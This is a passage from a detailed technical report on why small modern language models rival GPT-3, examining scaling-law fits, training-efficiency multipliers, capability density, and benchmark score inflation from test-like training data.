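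(The third column is off by one in the last digit because of rounding.) With the refit, the 7B model would need about 365 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times the original figure and ten times what Qwen3 8B was trained on.

The two formulas give nearly the same loss for GPT-3, and in both, a 7B model's smaller size raises its loss by 0.12 relative to GPT-3. They differ in how much of that increase a developer can offset with more training text. In the original, GPT-3's shortage of text adds 0.251 to its loss, so a 7B model can match GPT-3 by reducing its own text penalty to 0.13. In the refit, GPT-3's text penalty is only 0.132, so the 7B model has to reduce its own to 0.01. Getting that low takes an enormous amount of text, since each halving of the penalty requires almost seven times as much.

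Both formulas can fit the same experiments fairly well because, over a limited range, a low floor with a slow decline resembles a high floor with a faster decline. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Whether the remaining loss is a text penalty or part of the floor hardly matters within that range, but it matters a great deal at 15 or 36 trillion tokens.

Each fit also implies a minimum model size, below which no amount of text would bring a model to GPT-3's loss. This minimum is about 1.4 billion parameters in the original fit and about 6 billion in the refit. A 7B model is only just above the refit's minimum, so the number of tokens it would need to match GPT-3's loss is very sensitive to small changes. An 8B model would need 69 trillion tokens. If GPT-3's predicted loss were 0.01 higher, the 7B model would need 54 trillion, and if it were 0.01 lower,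 no number of tokens would be enough. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the colors only to about 0.01. They also left out five outlying runs, and with those included, a 7B model would never match GPT-3's loss.

So nobody should take 365 trillion as a measurement. The refit is still the better guide of the two, because it agrees with DeepMind's other methods, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter after fitting the formula to runs on a different collection of web text. But the refit supports only the claim that extra text brings a small model close to GPT-3's loss, after which more text helps very little. It predicts a loss of 2.022 for Llama 3 8B and 2.013 for Qwen3 8B, against 2.009 for GPT-3, so the small models roughly match GPT-3 by training on far more text but do not overtake it.

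### Outside the fitted range

Both formulas are applied here to models far outside the range they were fitted to. The largest model in the DeepMind experiments had about 16 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size, and Qwen3 8B was trained on some 70 times as many tokens as any model in those experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller DeepMind runs and used it to predict the larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) fitted the formula to models of varied shapes, and its predictions of the loss of models with 1 billion parameters were off by 11.8 to 13.4%. For a loss of 2, that is an error of about 0.25, much larger than any difference in the table above.

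When the formula is fitted to ordinary training runs, it probably overestimates how much overtraining helps. Sardana and colleagues fitted it several times to their own runs, first only to those with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and then with longer and longer ones included. Each time, the estimated benefit of extra text shrank or stayed about the same. With their constants from the shorter runs, a 7B model would match GPT-3 at about 6 trillion tokens, but with those from all the runs, it would fall just short however much text it was trained on. Neither result is precise, because they give the exponents to only two decimals.

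Both formulas may also underestimate GPT-3's loss. They predict the loss of a model of its size trained with DeepMind's methods and data, and OpenAI's training in 2020 may well have done worse. Touvron and colleagues list changes in LLaMA that GPT-3 did not have, including a different activation function (the operation that each layer applies to its intermediate results) and a different way of representing word order. If GPT-3's loss was even a few hundredths higher than predicted, small models would overtake it much sooner than the refit suggests, because of better methods as well as more text.

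### From loss to test scores

A lower loss usually goes with better scores. Across their 47 models, Sardana and colleagues found a tight relationship between loss and the average score over a broad set of tests, and each further drop in loss came with a larger gain than the last. The relationship was looser within single categories of test. But all their models learned from similar data by the same method, while GPT-3 and Qwen3 8B learned from different data by different methods.

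LLaMA 13B outscored GPT-3 on nine of eleven tests, even though its predicted loss is higher by 0.015 in the original fit and 0.04 in the refit. Both fits predict that Qwen3 0.6B is far too small to reach GPT-3's loss with any amount of training text, yet it also outscores GPT-3 on MMLU. Its higher score probably did not come from better prediction of text in general.

The two sizes of GPT-3 give a rough estimate of how much a drop in loss raises the MMLU score. Going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.125 in either fit, and it raised the score by 19 points. In the original formula, Qwen3 8B's predicted loss is 0.07 below GPT-3's, which at that rate would add about 11 points. Its actual lead is 33 points, and the refit predicts no lead at all. The rate may be too low, because the smaller GPT-3 scored at chance and later drops in loss seem to raise the score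 more. But even with the original formula, the rate would have to be three times higher for training text alone to explain the lead.

Scores on HellaSwag, which is closer to plain text prediction, barely changed with the extra tokens. LLaMA 7B scored 76.1% after 1 trillion tokens, and *BitStack* (2024), a paper on compressing models, measured the uncompressed Llama 2 7B at 76.0% after about 2 trillion. Between the same two models, the MMLU score rose by more than ten points. The extra text, and whatever else Meta changed, evidently helped much more with exam questions than with continuing a story. *BitStack* also reports LAMBADA scores of 73.9% for Llama 2 7B and 76.8% for the 13B version, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3.

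### GPT-3 and small models on the same text

The formulas would matter less if someone had measured how well GPT-3 and a small model predict the same unseen text. Loss per token is no use for this, because models divide text into tokens differently. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, notes that Llama 3's larger vocabulary covers a text in about 15% fewer tokens than Llama 2's. If both models predicted the whole text equally well, Llama 3 would have the higher loss per token simply because it had fewer tokens to spread the total over. (Token counts suffer from the same problem, so Llama 3's 15 trillion would be nearer 18 trillion in Llama 2's units.)

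*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a public collection of text from 22 sources, recommends bits per byte instead. This divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = loss per token × (tokens / bytes) / ln 2

*The Pile* tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, using a tenth of the test text to save money. It reports a score of 0.7177 bits per byte, where lower is better.

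*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) later compared newer models with GPT-3 on a version of the Pile with 17 of the 22 sources. GPT-3's score, derived from the earlier measurements, is 0.666, and lower is better. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.640, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.670, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.697. The newer models were tested on only about 1% of the test text, so the 0.004 difference between Gemma and GPT-3 is too small to show which is better.

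This is the closest to a direct test, and it fits the refit's near-tie for the 9B model. It fits less well for the 3B model, which is half the refit's minimum size but still came out ahead, and also beat a Gemma model three times as large. One possible reason is that the newer models' developers may have trained on parts of the Pile, including its test text, since it was public before any of these models existed. Another is that their training data contained more of the code, mathematics and scientific papers that make up much of the Pile, whereas GPT-3 was trained mostly on web pages and books.

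"The Pile" shows how much the kind of training text can matter. It reports results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 40 gigabytes of the Pile dataset, a tiny amount next to GPT-3's training data. The model was far worse than GPT-3 overall, at 0.943 bits per byte, but it did better on the mathematics problems, at 1.52 against GPT-3's 2.02, and slightly better on code and full-length biomedical papers.

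## Better data and training recipes

Training compute explains only part of why small models outscore GPT-3. Since 2020, developers have also changed their training data and methods, and either change can produce a better model from the same compute. Estimates of the gain in compute efficiency range from a few times to several thousand times, mostly because they measure different things.

### What developers changed

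A web page's code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Text extraction separates the article from the rest. A crude extractor keeps the menus and loses the article's equations, so the model is partly trained to predict menu text. Better extractors recover more usable text from the same pages.

Deduplication removes repeated text. The same press release may appear on thousands of sites, and a model learns little from the extra copies except how to reproduce the text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, developers typically break each document into short overlapping runs of words, condense those into a small set of numbers and compare these sets across documents.

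Classifiers then select pages. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 selected pages that resembled curated text, while some newer ones predict which pages will make a model perform better. Performance is often measured by benchmark scores, so selecting for it partly means selecting pages that resemble the tests.

Developers also added more code and mathematics to the training data, whereas GPT-3's training mix had no separate source for either. This may be one reason small models have gained most in those subjects.

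The training recipe covers the model's architecture and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. GPT-3 and today's small models are all transformers, a design from 2017, and the changes since then are modest. Rotary embeddings, for instance, represent how far apart two tokens are, whereas GPT-3 learned a separate code for each position in the text. RMSNorm is a simpler way to rescale the values passed between layers so that they don't grow out of control. Developers have also changed the optimiser, the rule that uses prediction errors to adjust the parameters.

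### Compute multipliers

Researchers compare such changes with a compute multiplier. If the old method needs C_old operations to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C_new, then

compute multiplier = C_old / C_new

Llama 2 7B roughly matched GPT-3 on MMLU with 8.4 × 10²² training operations, compared with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³, a multiplier of 3.75. On HellaSwag the multiplier must be lower, because Llama 2 7B did not reach GPT-3's score. The multiplier therefore depends on the test as well as the two models being compared.

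GPT-3's poor balance between model size and amount of training text explains little of the 3.75 multiplier, because Llama 2 7B was also badly balanced, in the opposite direction. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, well-balanced models could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute and Llama 2 7B's loss with about 45% less. These inefficiencies nearly cancel, so most of the multiplier has to come from better data, a better recipe or more skill with the test.

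Meta changed everything at once, so comparing two finished models can't show how much each change contributed. To isolate one change, researchers train small models with and without it at several compute budgets and plot performance against compute. They then compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same performance, and the ratio is the change's compute multiplier. If the two curves are parallel, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new method's curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with scale, and a figure measured on small models will be too low for large ones.

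Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of the main recipe changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Newer activation functions and ways of encoding position gave small gains, and different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Normalisation (the rescaling step) and the choice of optimiser mattered more, but each improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 2. As compute grew, a transformer with the newer components improved at nearly the same rate as one without them, so these gains probably don't become much larger at scale.

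### Data against recipes, 2019 to 2025

An experiment published in September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in a later revision of their paper, compared data and recipes directly. The experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and paired every recipe with every collection. The oldest recipe is from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and the newest is from OLMo 2, a recent open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier selected from scrapes of the whole web.

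They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, varying the model's size at each budget to find the best balance between size and amount of text. Every run used the same tokeniser and context window. They compared the models on OLMES, Gu and colleagues' standardised set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't compare them by loss, because each model had learned from a different kind of text and would do best on text of that kind.

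At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. By this measure, data contributed about three times as much as recipes.

When the experimenters changed data and recipes together, training efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes would give 44, so the two overlap a good deal in terms of compute. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid of combinations. But that finding is about scores rather than compute, and the grid had one run per combination. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to the recipe. Multiplying the separate gains from those changes would give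 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

The experimenters acknowledge that their runs were small; GPT-3 took some 30,000 times as much compute as the largest. They suggest that small models benefit more from careful selection because their capacity is limited, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who wants to train on many trillions of tokens would have to repeat it many times. The 12.0 figure may therefore be too high for a model like Llama 3 8B, which is small but trained on an enormous amount of text.

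The 3.7 may be too low. Many recipe changes were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, or to let them use more hardware at once, so their benefits don't show up in smaller runs. The experimenters also left out better tokenisers and changes that make a finished model cheaper to run. They could carefully tune only the peak learning rate, so they think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

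The choice of tests matters at least as much as scale. The Pile, one of the seven collections, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that its specialised texts, such as patents and legal opinions, help little with everyday questions in English. But the Pile's mathematics and code had helped a small model predict that kind of text better than GPT-3 did, so harder mathematics and coding tests could well have reversed the ranking of the two collections. The 12.0 measures how much public training text improved for these ten tests, and the experimenters expect other tests to give quite different numbers.

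Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence from larger runs in DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison of training collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. DataComp-LM reports a tenfold gain for its own filtered collection, but most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. This makes a large gain from data plausible beyond tiny models, though the tenfold figure comes from the collection's developers.

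### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a much larger estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper used over 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year and about 22,000-fold over the period. It measured performance by loss on two fixed collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank.

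Gundlach's team also used loss, and could account for a gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with transformers:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 levels of compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

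The two largest gains depend on scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one, and it kept growing. Models trained with little compute therefore gained far less from the same inventions. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, however, because the team trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extended their curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

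GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the factor of 352 doesn't help explain why small models beat it. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to about 10. Even that is too high, because the 2.6 includes a gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and none of the base models compared with GPT-3 earlier is of that type. Overtrained models also lose much of the gain from better balance. According to the refit, a model with about 34 billion parameters could have reached Llama 3 8B's loss with less than a fifth of the compute Meta used.

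So architecture and optimisers can explain little of the lead over GPT-3. This is consistent with the 2026 experiment, which found a modest figure of 3.7 for recipes. Gundlach's team left better data out of the 3,360 figure because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

### Estimates from released models

Instead of training new models, one can compare the models that developers have already released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) with 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, its release period and its developer. Their equation works with log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones (after a correction for guessing). Ten times the compute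 added 0.789 to the log-odds, and being released in the latest period added 0.692. The progress that developers shared was therefore worth

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

times the compute, over a little less than two years.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of typical small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the calculation excludes the compute used to train those larger models. Even among models from the same developer and period, one near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Differences this large are consistent with the wide MMLU gap between Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B.

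The study's most striking figures are for the least compute any model needed to reach a modest score of 15%, after the correction for guessing. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But picking the minimum from hundreds of models favors any model with an inflated score or an incomplete count of its compute.

The 50-fold figure compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made the Minitron models by removing parts of a larger trained model and retraining what was left to imitate the original. The study lists 10^21.4 training operations for Minitron 4B, enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens, so the count evidently leaves out the larger model's training. The 8,000-fold figure is even harder to believe, because it implies a model trained with about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That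 is less than a seven-hundredth of what OpenAI used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored at chance on the easier MMLU. Mertens and colleagues mention this result without showing the underlying comparison. An uncounted larger model or leaked questions seem more likely explanations than an 8,000-fold improvement in training.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the 2024 estimate from loss, has also made estimates from benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, excluded distilled models, and estimated a gain of about 6 times a year. The uncertainty is very large because they had to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and could do so only from three generations of Llama models. The second generation implied a gain of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implied 20.

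Anson Ho, who led both studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho guesses that the gain is about 10 times a year, including post-training, but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50. The review also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that took about as much training compute and does substantially better on MMLU. The difference works out to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years. This includes the effect of post-training, which GPT-3 did not have.

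MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate. It tracks which model needed the least training compute to reach each level on an index of benchmark scores, so, like the 8,000-fold figure, its estimate is based on record holders. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly others can catch up with a leading model, but it exaggerates how much training has improved in general.

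### The densing law

The compute multiplier leaves out the most obvious feature of small models, which is their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much performance a model gets from each parameter. They call it capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so an 8-billion-parameter model that performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

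To find the effective size, the team trained six reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on the answers to test questions from its size and amount of training text. A second curve, fitted to larger finished models, converts that loss into a score. The team then ran both curves backwards to convert any model's score into an effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score if trained on 1 trillion tokens.

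The team measured the density of 29 base models using MMLU, MATH, a set of reasoning puzzles and two coding tests. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density doubled every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and has a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If the trend held, then three or four months from now a developer could match today's best open model with half the parameters.

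Density can rise without a better method, because the reference model always trains on 1 trillion tokens, even when the real model trains on more. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be 2.9 with no improvement in data quality or recipe. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. The first LLaMA models had low density even though they trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, so most of the climb from 0.1 to 1 must come from better data, a better recipe or more exposure to the tests.

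The law can be checked against later models. A doubling every 3.3 months means about a twelvefold gain in a year, so a model with roughly 0.65 billion parameters should have matched Llama 3 8B (April 2024) by spring 2025. Qwen3 0.6B appeared that spring and scored 59.6% on GSM8K, ahead of Llama 3 8B's 55.3%. On MMLU it scored 52.8%, 14 points behind. The prediction did well on arithmetic but badly on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend for rare facts across 100 open models.

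### What inflated scores do to the estimates

Every estimate based on benchmark scores counts a higher score as a gain in training efficiency, even if the newer model scored higher because its training included more practice on the tests or more of the test questions. Only two of the estimates here are based on loss instead.

| Estimate | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss | About 3 times a year |
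| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss | 2.1 times a year |
| Experiment of September 2026 | Scores on ten tests | 1.57 times a year for data and recipe together |
| Mertens and colleagues | Scores on MMLU-Pro | 7.5 times in just under two years, shared by all developers |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on 38 benchmarks | About 6 times a year |
| MIRI | Index of benchmark scores | About 60 times a year |
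| Xiao and colleagues | Scores on five tests | Half the parameters every 3.3 months |

Even moderate score inflation has a large effect on the multiplier, because raising a score by a few points takes a great deal of compute. Suppose a group of newer models scores 30% on MMLU-Pro because of practice or leaked questions, but would otherwise score 20%. The log-odds rise by 0.54, which the equation from the secret sauce study converts to a multiplier of 4.8. Inflation from 20% to 33% would produce the entire multiplier of 7.5. Nothing in the study indicates that inflation was that large, but its method could not have detected it.

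Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models because post-training data may resemble the tests, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix such data into pretraining too. They also say that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks, and they planned to repeat the measurement with new tests.

Training on multiple-choice questions is less likely to improve a model's loss on a fixed text than its multiple-choice scores. Contamination can still affect the loss on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, because most developers train on Wikipedia. Loss may also fail to reflect real improvements, since a model that has become much better at mathematics may predict an encyclopedia no better than before.

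If score inflation accounted for most of the measured progress, rates based on scores should be far higher than rates based on loss. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecaster's survey of such estimates, puts most of them at 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, whether they are based on loss, MMLU or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is evidence against very large inflation, at least on those two tests. It can't exclude moderate inflation, because the rate based on loss is so uncertain. In the conference version of the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues give a range of 2 to 22 months for each halving of the compute required, which is equivalent to 1.5 to 64 times a year.

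## Practice on the form of the test

Developers can raise a model's score on a test by giving it practice on questions of the same form, even if the model learns nothing more about the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call this training on the test task, propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. When they did this, newer models lost nearly all of their lead on MMLU and GSM8K over older models with the same training compute.

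### How practice gets into pretraining

The most direct way to give a model practice on the form of a test is to mix instruction data into its pretraining text. Instruction data consists of requests paired with good responses, and much of it comes from the training questions of older benchmarks. Developers once kept it for post-training, but Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo (an open model from 2024) all used it in pretraining, according to their reports. A model trained on thousands of four-option questions learns to answer with the letter of one of the options, though its developers can still call it a base model.

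Developers can also rewrite ordinary text to look more like question answering, as Stability AI did with some of the pretraining data for its StableLM 2 models. A paragraph about photosynthesis might become a question about which gas leaves absorb, followed by the answer. The fact is the same, but the model gets practice in producing it when asked.

Developers can also give a model practice less visibly, by choosing its training data according to benchmark scores. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing candidates on benchmarks. Pages that resemble the tests raise those scores, so a model can get extra practice even if no one decides to add quizzes. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes this selection explicit. It ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains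 a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and uses it to select a tenth of the whole collection.

Practice at answering questions can make up for a large difference in model size. In 2020, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points more than GPT-3, which had sixteen times as many parameters.

### Giving every model the same practice

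Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the quiz pages in it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got around this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters, choosing only models with a known number of training tokens so that they could calculate the training compute. They split the models at November 2023, because reports on models from about then onwards start to mention the practices described above. They tested all the models with the same software and fitted this equation to the scores:

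A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K. Models trained with little compute do no better than guessing, and c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise. Below that point the "max" keeps the first term at zero, and above it the score rises by α for each unit increase in log C. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score, on average, than older models with the same compute.

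That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models, training them a little further on a small, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems with solutions. They went through the data three times with each model. Three passes through the larger set, of 200 million tokens, added only 0.03% to Llama 2 7B's original training data.

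After this fine-tuning, the gap between older and newer models on each test was about half a point and not statistically significant. The older models were slightly ahead on MMLU. They had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose more than ten points from chance. The newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had this kind of practice.

A poorly chosen learning rate could have held the newer models back during fine-tuning, so the team searched for the best rate for each of them on MMLU and left the older models with their original settings. This moved the newer models from half a point behind to half a point ahead. When the team moved the cutoff between older and newer models to September 2023 or January 2024, the newer models still had a large lead before fine-tuning and no significant lead after it. The team also ignored dates and compared models trained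 on both English and Chinese with models trained mainly on English. The bilingual models led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, but had no significant lead once every model had the same practice.

If practice explains the gap, giving older models practice should reproduce it. The team fine-tuned a copy of each older model with a single pass through the data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did, perhaps because some newer models had no practice. When the team then fine-tuned both groups, the difference disappeared. The team also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 74% of the time with the original older models and 53% with the fine-tuned copies, where guessing gives 50%.

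Equal fine-tuning also reduces the measured progress in the best score models reach with a given amount of compute. This progress can be measured by plotting the best score at each level of compute, first for only the older models and then for all of them. The area between the two curves represents progress since November 2023. Equal fine-tuning cut that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

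A gap that isn't significant could still be real. In a separate analysis, the team estimated how much newer models gained from anything other than practice. The estimate was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. So the data would also fit a real improvement of about six points on GSM8K at equal compute, which is much less than 19 points.

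### Lettered options or leaked questions

Leaked test questions are the obvious alternative explanation for the newer models' lead. Nearly all 56 models came out after MMLU and GSM8K were public, so leaks could have reached both groups, but the newer models' training data probably contained more copies because the questions had been public longer. Equal fine-tuning already counts against this explanation, because practice on other questions would not give the older models the leaked answers. If leaks had caused the newer models' lead, most of it should have remained after the fine-tuning.

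A better check is to keep the questions and change only their form. Evaluators usually scored ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in cloze form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran both with lettered options, as in MMLU, and ran MMLU in cloze form.

| Test | Scoring | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Cloze | 0.1* | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4* |
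| HellaSwag | Cloze | 1.2* | – |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9* |
| MMLU | Cloze | 0.8* | – |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5* |

(The gaps are in percentage points at equal compute. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically different from zero, in whichever direction.)

The newer models had a significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag only when the answer options were labelled with letters, and their lead on MMLU disappeared when the letters were removed. Better handling of lettered options fits this pattern well. Memorisation doesn't, because a model that had memorised the answers should also give the correct answer's text a high probability under cloze scoring. The questions used to fine-tune the models for MMLU also closed the gap on HellaSwag, although they have little in common with the scenes HellaSwag describes.

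A leaked quiz page may print the options with letters and give the answer only as "C". A model could memorise the letter without connecting it to the text of the option, which would help only under multiple-choice scoring. This is a weak explanation for HellaSwag results, though, because the usual form of that test has no letters to memorise.

From the same experiment, the team suggested that newer models don't necessarily know more than older ones with the same compute. That is less certain, because cloze scoring can hide real differences in knowledge between strong models. Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options but only 69.0% with cloze scoring, and the best models may all level off near that lower score.

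Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then looked at five harder tests, including GPQA and MuSR. Hugging Face had picked these two for its public leaderboard partly because their questions were unlikely to have leaked. GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, was still new. Newer models led older ones by about 1.5 points on both tests, and the lead disappeared when both groups got the same fine-tuning. This is further evidence that newer models can outscore older ones without leaked questions.

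The adjustment worked less well on MMLU-Pro, where the gap fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest problems in MATH, where it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Both gaps remained significant. On MMLU-Pro the practice may have been the wrong kind, since most of the fine-tuning questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. When the team deleted six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. They suspect a similar mismatch for MATH, because its problems contain far more typeset equations than the practice data, but they didn't test this. Some of the newer models' lead in competition mathematics may well be real.

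### OLMo 7B and OLMo 1.7 7B

OLMo 7B is a useful case because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data. In April 2024, two months after the first version, Ai2 released OLMo 1.7 7B. Ai2's announcement, *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), gives an MMLU score of 52%, an increase of 24 points. The new model was no larger and was trained on less text, about 2.05 trillion tokens compared with 2.5 trillion for the original, according to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1.7-7B*. So the increase can't have come from more parameters or more compute.

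Ai2 credits better data, a new two-stage training procedure and changes to the architecture. Some of the data changes should help with almost any task. Ai2 removed more near copies, cutting 48% of the tokens from one of its web collections, and added scientific papers, mathematical web pages and a new collection of code. Other changes look more like practice for the test. Ai2 added Flan, a large set of instruction data built from existing benchmarks, and used all of Flan in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. It also filtered the web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of questions and answers written mostly by GPT-4.

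Gu and colleagues gave both versions the same tests, scored each with lettered options (multiple choice) and without them (cloze), and kept the better result. They call the new version OLMo-7B-0424, which Ai2's *Release notes* list as the same model. On MMLU, the original's better score was 40.5%, from cloze, and the new version's was 54.4%, from multiple choice. By this measure the improvement was 14 points, so about ten of the announced 24 points came from testing the original in a format it couldn't use.

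The original had not learned that format after 2.5 trillion tokens, while the new version began to learn it after about 400 billion. The kind of training text evidently matters more for this skill than the amount.

The remaining 14 points can't all count as new knowledge either. Under cloze scoring, the new version gained only two points on HellaSwag and on PIQA, and five on WinoGrande. But its best score rose from 70.8% to 85.8% on CommonsenseQA and from 56.5% to 76.1% on Social IQa, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. On CommonsenseQA it beat Llama 3 70B, which scored 83.2%. Llama 3 70B is ten times the size of this 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on several times as much text, so the smaller model is unlikely to have more common sense. A likelier explanation is that Flan includes training questions from both tests. Practicing on them would be legitimate, but it would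 make the scores a poor guide to everyday reasoning in general.

### High-quality data and test-like data

Researchers often judge the quality of training data by the benchmark scores of models trained on it. Pages that resemble the tests then count as high-quality, regardless of what else they teach. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason some collections score so well. They cite the collection from DataComp-LM, a 2024 comparison that reported a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. Its filter used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text, so it favored web pages that read like answers to a user's question.

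Their study did not test this suggestion directly. One could test it by training two models on different collections, fine-tuning both on the same practice questions, and checking whether the model with the "better" data keeps its lead. If it does, it learned something from that data that a little practice can't replace.

Skill with lettered options can't be the whole reason for the gains. In the 2026 experiment on data and recipes, newer data produced a twelvefold gain in models trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations. Models that small can hardly use lettered options. In the study of 56 models, the older ones needed about 1.3 × 10²² operations to rise above chance on MMLU, and still needed 5.6 × 10²⁰ after practising on 64,000 questions. The gains in the 2026 experiment must therefore have come from the subjects or the style of the text. Text that covers the same subjects as a test may teach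 something useful, so text can be both test-like and better.

### Later studies and criticism

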